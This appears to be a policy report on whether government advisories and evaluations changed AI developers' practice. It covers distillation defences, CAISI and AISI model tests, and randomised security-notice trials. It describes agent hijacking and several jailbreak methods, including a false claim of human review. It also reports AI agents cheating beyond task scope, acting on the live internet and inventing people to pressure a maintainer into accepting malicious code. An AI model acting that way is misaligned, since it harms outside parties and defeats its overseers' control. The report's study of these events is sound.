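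DeepSeek had already denied part of the allegation. During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train its underlying model could have contained AI-generated text. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about similar claims by Anthropic in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the American companies hold the request records and the Chinese companies hold the training data.

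How much the Chinese companies gained is also disputed. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' model development. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a developer can gain a lot in areas where it lacks its own training methods, but most distillation is "rather benign" processing of data it already has. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict AI models. Anthropic replies that in its own research, fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected were enough to improve a model significantly. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has better data on the campaigns than most of its critics.

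### What developers were already doing

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks. According to Lawfare, Google cited one that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

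| Date | Developer | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Shows users only a summary of the reasoning of its o1 model |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI, with Microsoft | Bans accounts suspected of distillation |
| February 2025 | xAI | Hides part of Grok 3's reasoning, which Elon Musk says is meant to prevent distillation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Introduces identity checks for organisations that want some advanced models |
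| May 2025 | Google | Replaces Gemini's full reasoning with summaries |
| By February 2026 | Anthropic | Runs software that detects extraction, checks some types of account more strictly, and shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | Strengthens its detection software when it launches Claude Fable 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic | Applies "preserved thinking" to accounts created from this date |
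| 8 September 2026 | | The three agencies publish their advisory |
| 24 September 2026 | Anthropic | Starts charging for some requests that it blocks |
| By 12 October 2026 | Anthropic | Stops accounts from reusing reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for an unrelated account |

All the defences after the advisory are Anthropic's, so the table cannot show how OpenAI, Google or xAI responded to it.

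Anthropic explains the August change in *Preserved thinking*. The change affects customers who use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. Anthropic sends them Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and their software returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers had found they could make Claude reveal the hidden reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. The API now returns an error if those parts have changed. Anthropic began with new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and has since applied the rule to all API accounts that use the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models.

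Anthropic's earlier defences had not stopped the campaigns from growing. The company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total for all three companies in its February accusation. It counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, compared with about 150,000 in February's account. Better detection could explain some of this increase. Even so, Anthropic was already looking for suspicious accounts, banning them and sharing what it learned, and it was still losing a great deal of data. The agencies' advice to do these things would have helped Anthropic only if the agencies explained how to do them better.

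### The fall Anthropic reported in October

On 12 October Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by "around 90 to 99%". It called this "early evidence". The Straits Times quoted Anthropic as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, which is the same estimate. By this estimate, distillers still obtain roughly 1 to 10 percent of the original amount, a tenfold range of uncertainty.

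The baseline matters because distillation comes in bursts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If Anthropic compared October with a peak like that, some of the fall may be because Alibaba had finished collecting what it needed. Distillers also change plans when new models appear. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of one Claude release. An average over many months would be a more convincing baseline than a single busy week.

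Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so a distiller that learned to imitate an ordinary customer could keep collecting data without appearing in the figures. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* pointed out that the result had not been independently audited and covered only Anthropic's own platform. Distillers may have gone elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and a rival's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reported that Anthropic acknowledges it does not know how long its new defences will hold.

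The advisory probably did not cause much of the fall. Preserved thinking took effect eight days before the agencies published the advisory, and Anthropic had said in February that it was developing safeguards for its API. Anthropic started charging for blocked requests 16 days after publication, but none of the three main recommendations mentions charging. An official could still have encouraged the August change in private. Anthropic was already giving the authorities information, and the White House had promised in April to share its own, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

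### Which recommendations were new?

The agencies' first recommendation was to detect anomalous use, which OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. According to Help Net Security, the agencies told companies to look for signs such as accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and many accounts acting in coordination. In February, Anthropic had described finding synchronised traffic and shared payment methods across DeepSeek's accounts. A company might still have learned from the advisory about a sign it had missed, but outsiders cannot see which signs a company's detection software uses.

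Companies were also already sharing intelligence with each other before September. Other companies had seen the same attackers on their own platforms and helped Anthropic confirm some of its February accusations. Companies share such information privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether they shared more after September. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic was still calling for collaboration across the industry in its October announcement, which suggests that the company did not think existing efforts were enough.

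The recommendation to subtly alter answers differs most from what developers have said they do. Anthropic's published defences are mostly visible to the person they affect, who sees a summary, gets an error message or loses an account. The agencies suggested that companies could also vary their answers, limit the depth of the reasoning, or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. A company that did this would have good reason to keep it secret, because a distiller who knew could look for the altered data and discard it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer adopted the recommendation or was already following it.

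Anthropic had at least used a similar technique for another purpose. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an essay written before the advisory, discusses measures that made Claude less effective on requests about building frontier language models. The author worried that these measures would also affect legitimate researchers, because the boundary between frontier development and other AI research is blurred and Anthropic's filters had often been too cautious.

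### Altered answers and legitimate users

Altering answers raises the same worry on a larger scale. Anthropic says that its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, but even this could affect many people. Suppose a provider receives 100 million legitimate requests a day and 3 million from distillers. Its system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legitimate requests and correctly flags 90 percent of the others:

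0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 legitimate requests flagged

0.9 × 3,000,000 = 2,700,000 distillation requests flagged

About 4 percent of the flagged requests are then legitimate. If the defences reduce distillers' requests to 30,000 a day, the system flags 27,000 of those but still flags 100,000 legitimate ones, which make up about 79 percent of all flagged requests. As distillers give up, a growing share of the altered answers goes to legitimate customers, unless the provider makes its detection more accurate.

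When Anthropic wrongly blocks a request, the customer at least knows that something has gone wrong, although Clubic notes that Anthropic may now charge for the request. A customer who receives a secretly weakened answer may rely on it, or may think the model is bad at the task.

Some innocent people would receive altered answers even if the provider identified every distiller correctly. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and gave Claude's answers to those customers, who thought they were using Kimi. Resellers also mix distillation with ordinary traffic, and some of them use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. If a provider altered all the answers sent to such an account, it could give worse answers to a programmer who had nothing to do with distillation.

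The agencies tried to limit this harm. They suggested some changes to suspected distillers' responses that would keep the information correct, such as reaching the same conclusion by a different line of reasoning or making the style inconsistent. They also advised companies to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. Without this notice, which ordinary customers would not get, a government or other evaluator could unknowingly test a weakened version.

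Another option is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs so that they reveal less about the model. The agencies acknowledged that strengthening this protection can make a model less accurate and less useful.

Open defences also have drawbacks. Preserved thinking can cause errors for developers who edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. But Anthropic can tell those developers what has changed and how to adapt, whereas disclosing a secret alteration would defeat its purpose.

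### Who was advising whom?

The advisory may have changed what companies did, or endorsed what they were already doing. Companies may also have supplied much of the information about the threat, then welcomed the advisory for repeating it with official backing.

There is little sign that the advisory changed practice at Anthropic, the developer with the best-documented defences. The record suggests instead that it endorsed Anthropic's existing approach. In February, more than six months before the advisory, Anthropic divided its response to distillation into detection, intelligence sharing, access controls and countermeasures that would make Claude's outputs less useful to distillers. The agencies' three recommendations largely overlap with these measures, and the agencies also recommended stronger identity checks.

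The order of events also suggests that information moved from companies to government. In a February post, Anthropic called for coordinated action by the industry, cloud providers and policymakers, and said it was passing technical indicators to the authorities. A White House memo on distillation followed in April. Anthropic published a policy paper on the subject in May, during President Trump's trip to China, according to Sokhansanj. In September the agencies accused all three companies that Anthropic had named in February. They also described the campaigns as "industrial-scale", as Anthropic and the White House had, though the phrase is common.

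The agencies' list differs from the seven companies named in Anthropic's September report. It adds StepFun and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies also made claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok that must have come from other developers, their own intelligence or both. Companies probably supplied some of the information about the threat, but proving this would require tracing particular claims in the advisory to a company's records.

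Anthropic could gain from official support even if it learned nothing from the advisory. It favours export controls on advanced chips, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. Lawmakers are likely to take an accusation more seriously from three security agencies than from a competitor of the accused. The accusation may still be true, but the conduct the agencies condemned also occurs in the US. Engadget reported that Musk had admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at xAI, one of the companies the advisory was meant to protect.

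### Where self-interest stops

Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic to defend against distillation, and it did so without being ordered to. But supporters and critics of voluntary advice both expect a firm to protect itself, so Anthropic's response gives little reason to expect the same when a developer's product mainly endangers other people.

Distillation poses some danger to people other than the developer whose model is copied. In April, the White House warned that it can strip away a model's guardrails, Axios reported. Anthropic argues that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to a copy. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says Zhipu took cybersecurity skills from American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged the most cyber-capable open-weights model to date. A developer that guards against distillation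 to protect its own business reduces this danger only as a side effect.

Self-interest also gives a company less reason to share intelligence about attacks than to detect them. If Zhipu switches from distilling Claude to distilling a rival's model, Anthropic has protected itself, and warning the rival would help a competitor. Anthropic was sharing such information before the advisory, so it evidently saw some benefit, perhaps because it needed the same help in return.

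The agencies also wanted cloud platforms and API aggregators, which give customers access to several developers' models, to take part in the sharing. These companies can earn money from a distiller's requests and lose much less than the developer when somebody copies its model. Some may still cooperate because they depend on developers for access to the models. If aggregators under no such pressure began reporting suspicious customers after September 2026, that would be better evidence that advice changes behavior than anything Anthropic did to protect Claude.

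## Government tests of named AI models

The distillation advisory mainly asked AI companies to protect their own business. Two government institutes, one American and one British, test the same companies' models for dangers to customers and other people as well. They publish some results and name the model tested, so outsiders can check whether the developer's next model still has any weakness they found.

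### Testers without the power to give orders

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name and told it to help develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains, and CAISI has since become CAISSI. Nearly all its published work carries the older name.

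Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their security.

Neither institute can order a developer to fix a model or delay a release. Developers give the institutes access to their models by agreement and could presumably end it, which gives the institutes a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

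In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic gave both institutes the scores its filters assigned to each request. This access can help the institutes find some flaws that criminals, who lack it, would struggle to find.

The institutes publish much less than they learn. They tell the developer the details of a flaw, and most of their public reports measure what models can do, such as how well they hack. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A developer that wanted to act on such a report would have to work out what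 to change.

### What cooperating developers fixed

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that the institutes had found in their products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the most specific case, which involves ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for a customer. CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker control that computer remotely and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. Its testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

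CAISI very probably caused that repair. ChatGPT Agent was already on the market, OpenAI's own testers had missed the flaws, and CAISI's specialists had almost dismissed them. OpenAI would have been very unlikely to fix them the same day without being told. Someone else, possibly a criminal, might have found them later.

From May to August 2025, AISI tried to break the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing products, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of the filters. It did not say how long each change took or how many of the reported problems remained.

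Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block attempts to misuse Claude. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched this weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, that disguised harmful conversations so the filters missed them. Anthropic rebuilt the safeguard's architecture to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic gave no dates for these repairs.

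Both companies chose which flaws to describe and had reason to show that voluntary testing works. NIST referred readers to the companies' own posts when it wrote about the improvements. OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and AISI could have objected publicly if this was wrong.

AISI also reported that its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is good evidence that safeguards improved, but not that AISI caused the improvement, since OpenAI alone had arranged more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards. AISI could still break every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

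In all these cases, the institutes told the developer before the public, as with the staged disclosure of flaws in DNA screening software. Publication therefore did not cause the repairs described in September 2025. The repairs are evidence for giving government testers private access, but they provide little evidence about what a published warning can do alone.

### DeepSeek and the test that nobody repeated

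CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help because DeepSeek publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and announced the results on 30 September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI tested for agent hijacking, the kind of attack it had used on ChatGPT Agent. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and the American models with 8 percent.

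CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to a business that downloads the weights and adds no safeguards, but they don't account for any extra protection in DeepSeek's online service.

The Trump administration was probably not trying to improve DeepSeek's security. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST described the risks to application developers, consumers and national security, so the evaluation was aimed mainly at DeepSeek's potential customers, who could choose another model or add protections whatever DeepSeek did. A better model from DeepSeek would not have helped people who kept using the version they had already downloaded.

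No later official test shows whether the weakness shrank. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported the next month on the model's abilities, censorship and download numbers. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it reported only on ability and cost. In July AISI published results on the same model's hacking ability. None of the three reports seems to include a hijacking result to compare with the one from 2025.

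The closest thing to a follow-up is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying to develop exploits (working methods of attacking software) or from carrying out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. The failure of the safeguards suggests that the bad publicity about DeepSeek had not led Moonshot to build protections against such uses. But UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test does not show how much better those safeguards would have worked.

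Politics may explain why CAISI did not repeat the hijacking test. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI lacked permanent leadership and had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna is an opponent of the administration, but CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and Kimi K3 do omit censorship. He did not mention hijacking, so the political explanation for not repeating that test is a guess.

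American developers have not solved hijacking either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a wide gap between two American companies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that a model's ability did not reliably predict its resistance to hijacking. DeepSeek's poor result in 2025 may therefore be due as much to the effort it put into preventing hijacking as to its distance from the American government.

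The organisers gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models, and hope to update the results quarterly. If they also test DeepSeek's models, they could show whether developers that receive attack data improve faster than those that only read about their weaknesses.

### Agents that acted on the live internet

On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that every model in its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat by doing something prohibited or outside the scope of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of cases, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A week later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that agents in a routine AISI test had been targeting real people and organisations.

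AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

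In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, the developers' filters against hacking were off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI also admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. The agents began misbehaving on 25 July, four days after AISI published its warning about cheating. Four days is a short time, but AISI had known the results before it published them and had not yet acted on its own warning.

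AISI then changed its own practice. It promised tighter network controls and monitoring that could block an agent during a test, and published an update on its new security measures on 1 October.

### Which came first?

Developers also changed their practice that summer, and the dates help to show why.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
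| 21 July | AISI reports that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations |
| 28 July | AISI discovers the unsanctioned actions in its own test |
| 29 July | Irregular, a private testing firm, tells OpenAI of a separate incident |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during its evaluations |
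| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI what it found |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report; OpenAI promises to review third-party testing |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | AISI reports on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks |

Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations five days before AISI discovered the incident, so neither a private message about it nor the August report can have been the reason. The halt evidently did not cover AISI, which was still running Mythos 5 on 25 July. Anthropic's own incidents or the news about Hugging Face are more likely causes. The cheating report of 21 July came early enough to have played a part, though nothing connects it with Anthropic's decision. Anthropic later published a list of the changes it had made in August, which it introduced with its own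 three incidents. AISI's findings were public by then and may have influenced some of the changes.

OpenAI stated its reasons more directly in *Path to Astra* (2026), explaining that it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to improve isolation, monitoring and the training that teaches models to respect limits. It held back some larger runs for longer, and built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. It credited none of this to AISI. The pause was an expensive response to a real attack, and the attack is enough to explain it, although a company might prefer to say that it learned from its own mistakes.

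AISI's August report had a smaller visible effect. On the day it appeared, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access, and sets rules for monitoring and for stopping a test. OpenAI probably timed this promise to the report's publication. But Irregular had told OpenAI about its own incident six days earlier, and AISI had told it about the other one the day before, so OpenAI had reason to conduct the review even without the published report.

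Private findings led to repairs in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 developers responded most strongly to their own accidents. In either year, at most the timing of a promise can be traced to publication.

### A known problem at the launch of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulation that drew on earlier incidents, with no real system at risk and the filters against hacking turned off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally attacked other systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope. AISI warned that models may behave differently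 when they detect they are in a simulation.

OpenAI had given a more favourable account at launch, when its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. In another simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

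Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI mostly measured whether Astra obeyed explicit restrictions, whereas AISI's original instructions were more open to interpretation. Astra may obey a clear prohibition more reliably than its predecessor but act more freely without one. That would explain why clearer instructions reduced the attacks, though not why some continued. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the less charitable explanation that OpenAI trains away each failure it knows about and leaves the underlying problem in place. Astra's good result on the test derived from OpenAI's accident and bad result on AISI's fit that explanation, but two tests are too few to confirm it.

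OpenAI knew about the problem before the launch. The LessWrong post quotes an AISI finding from OpenAI's safety documentation that Astra carried out malicious actions in up to 12 percent of runs when instructions were ambiguous. It is unclear why this is lower than the later figure of 29.2 percent. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring designed to stop unauthorised actions. AISI acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, so the release was not necessarily reckless. But OpenAI had announced the monitoring as part of its response to Hugging Face, and there is no public sign that AISI's private finding changed the model or its release date.

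Private access had very different results in 2025 and 2026. CAISI had told OpenAI about two software flaws that engineers could repair in a day. AISI's finding, which OpenAI received when it was about to launch, concerned how a model tends to behave. A developer can change that only by retraining the model or limiting what it can access.

### Harm to other people

The flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered OpenAI's paying customers, so OpenAI would also have suffered if criminals had exploited the flaws. A biological weapon made with a model's help would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the model's developer. OpenAI and Anthropic still spent months strengthening safeguards against misuse, and they invited government testers to attack those safeguards. On this evidence, self-interest does not fully explain which advice firms follow, though sceptics say it does.

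OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills and warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, accepting some commercial cost to protect people other than its customers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributed these measures to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, under which it had rated Astra's hacking ability as "Critical". California can now penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so these measures were no longer purely voluntary.

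The incidents of July 2026 first harmed or threatened other organisations, but they also brought the developers bad publicity and possible legal claims. AISI had described the same tendency to cheat in a report on 21 July, and no developer publicly paused anything in response. Comparing the responses to the report and the incidents is weak evidence, because Anthropic halted its evaluations two days after the report for reasons it may not have fully disclosed, and OpenAI was already dealing with Hugging Face. The comparison still fits the pattern at Pan Am and Equifax, where top managers acted decisively only after a disaster damaged the company itself.

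Distillation mainly threatens the developer, and Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue to prevent it. Comparing this fairly with a harm to people outside the company would require knowing what each company spent on both problems and how much each measure reduced the danger. No developer has published these figures.

When a model's abilities are the danger, the government may advise potential victims rather than the developer. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to urge all organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and warned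 that any from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said that only the urgency was new, not the recommended measures. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, so organisations that followed the advice were preparing for a model already on sale.

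## How to test whether an assessment changed practice

No government seems to have chosen at random which firms would receive a threat assessment. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers found security flaws in thousands of organisations' systems and randomly chose which owners to notify. Random choice deals with the selection effect because it splits firms that were about to act anyway roughly evenly between the two groups. If the notified owners then fix more flaws than the others, by a margin too large for chance to explain, the notices caused the difference.

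### What randomised notices achieved

Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that many websites used, became public on 7 April 2014. On 24 April researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They excluded devices that administrators probably could not update and identified 4,648 contacts responsible for most of the rest. They emailed a random half of these contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May, giving each a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide.

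Within a day of the first half of the contacts being emailed, 20.6 percent of them had repaired at least one machine, compared with 10.8 percent of the second half, who had not yet been emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5 and 26.8 percent. The email had added 12.7 percentage points, and about two-thirds of the emailed contacts that acted would have done so by then without it. The second half caught up after it was emailed, and both halves levelled off at around 57 percent.

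In early 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues randomly divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups (*Hey, You Have a Problem*). They reported the flaws in four of the groups, using a different channel for each: general email addresses such as "webmaster", the domain name's registered owner, the hosting company, and computer emergency response teams. They did not notify the fifth group until the trial ended. Most of the sites had flaws in WordPress, popular software for building websites, whose makers had already released updates. The other 925 had flaws in site-specific code, and their owners probably didn't know about them.

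| Trial | Fixed with a notice | Fixed without one | Difference | Share of fixes due to the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points | 32% |
| WordPress flaws, after a month | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 points | 10% |
| Site-specific flaws, after a month | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 points | 83% |

The last column divides the difference by the rate among those who received a notice. Notices explained most of the repairs when owners learned something new from them, and few when owners were already installing updates. Comparing flaws is less reliable than comparing groups within a row, because the sites with site-specific flaws were also more popular and probably had better staff. Chance also contributed, because nine of those sites shared a faulty component that a single repair fixed, and none of the nine happened to be in the control group. Without them, the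 notices would still have added about nine points.

Most of the security reports seem never to have reached anyone. Stock and colleagues could confirm receipt of only 2,064 of 35,832, or 5.8 percent. When site owners did read a report, they fixed the site about 40 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure the effect of reading a report, because people who open security reports are more likely to fix their sites anyway.

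In *You've Got Vulnerability*, another trial from 2016, Li, Durumeric and colleagues varied both the message and the recipient. They studied industrial control systems reachable from the public internet, firewalls with gaps, and "amplifiers", which are servers that attackers can use to flood a website with traffic. Sending a detailed email directly to the network's registered contact worked best. After two weeks, three times as many of these contacts as in the control group had fixed at least one control system, and 2.4 times as many had fixed a firewall. But even the best approach got at most 18 percent of contacts to act, and many of those fixed only some of their machines.

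The firewall result is less certain than the other two because the study had no true control group. The researchers felt obliged to warn every owner before a related study came out, so they used repairs in the 25 days before the notices as a baseline.

Li and colleagues asked US-CERT, the American response team that later issued the Apache Struts alert, to pass on some of the notices. The owners those notices were meant for fixed their systems no faster than owners who were sent nothing. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded the notices, and one foreign team confirmed that it had received none. The result therefore shows what happens when an intermediary does not forward a warning, and does not show how firms respond to a warning from a government.

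A second email to contacts who had not acted for a month had no detectable effect. Changing the medium may work better than repeating the message. In a trial with 1,359 German website operators, *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) found letters markedly more effective than emails. For *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (2025), Hennig, Veit and colleagues interviewed 42 website owners who had not repaired their sites after being notified. Many had overlooked the message or taken it for spam, regardless of who sent it.

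### Naming the firms in public

In 2014 He, Lee and colleagues tested whether publicity changes what firms do (*Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*). They measured how much spam left the networks of 7,919 American organisations. Infected computers send most spam, so a firm that sends a lot probably has weak security. The researchers matched the organisations in threes by industry and size, according to Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, a university article on the study. One organisation in each group received nothing. Another received private emails giving its spam volume, the offending internet addresses and its rank among its peers. The third received similar emails and also learned that anyone could look up its results on a public website.

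Neither treatment had a significant effect across all the organisations. Among the quarter that had been sending the most spam, public listing did reduce it. The estimated coefficient was about −0.28 on a logarithmic scale:

e^(−0.28) ≈ 0.76

These firms sent about 24 percent less spam than similar firms in the control group. Brooks reports a drop of a third. Over the full six months, private emails had no significant effect, even on the heaviest spammers.

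An effect that appears in only one of four subgroups is more likely to be a fluke than an effect in the whole sample. The researchers had at least predicted that publicity would work best on heavy spammers. *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, a later trial, also supports them. In that trial, 631 Asian firms sent significantly less spam than a control group after researchers emailed them their rankings and published the results. Every treated firm got both the email and the publicity, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

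These results bear on the dispute over self-interest. Private notices led to more repairs of Heartbleed and exposed control systems, which mainly endanger their owners, but had little or no effect on spam and amplifiers, which mainly harm strangers. Sceptics of voluntary advice would predict this pattern. Li and colleagues suggested another reason for the amplifier result: the owners had already ignored several earlier campaigns and were probably careless in general. Nobody has run the same trial with two flaws that differ only in whom they harm.

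### How a direct notice differs from a public report

The notices in these trials told owners which of their machines had a flaw. A public threat assessment leaves each firm to work out whether the danger applies to it, which Equifax failed to do. A direct notice is also easier to act on because it goes to a named contact. If such specific notices prompted only a minority of recipients to act, the information in a general report would probably prompt a smaller share to act on its own.

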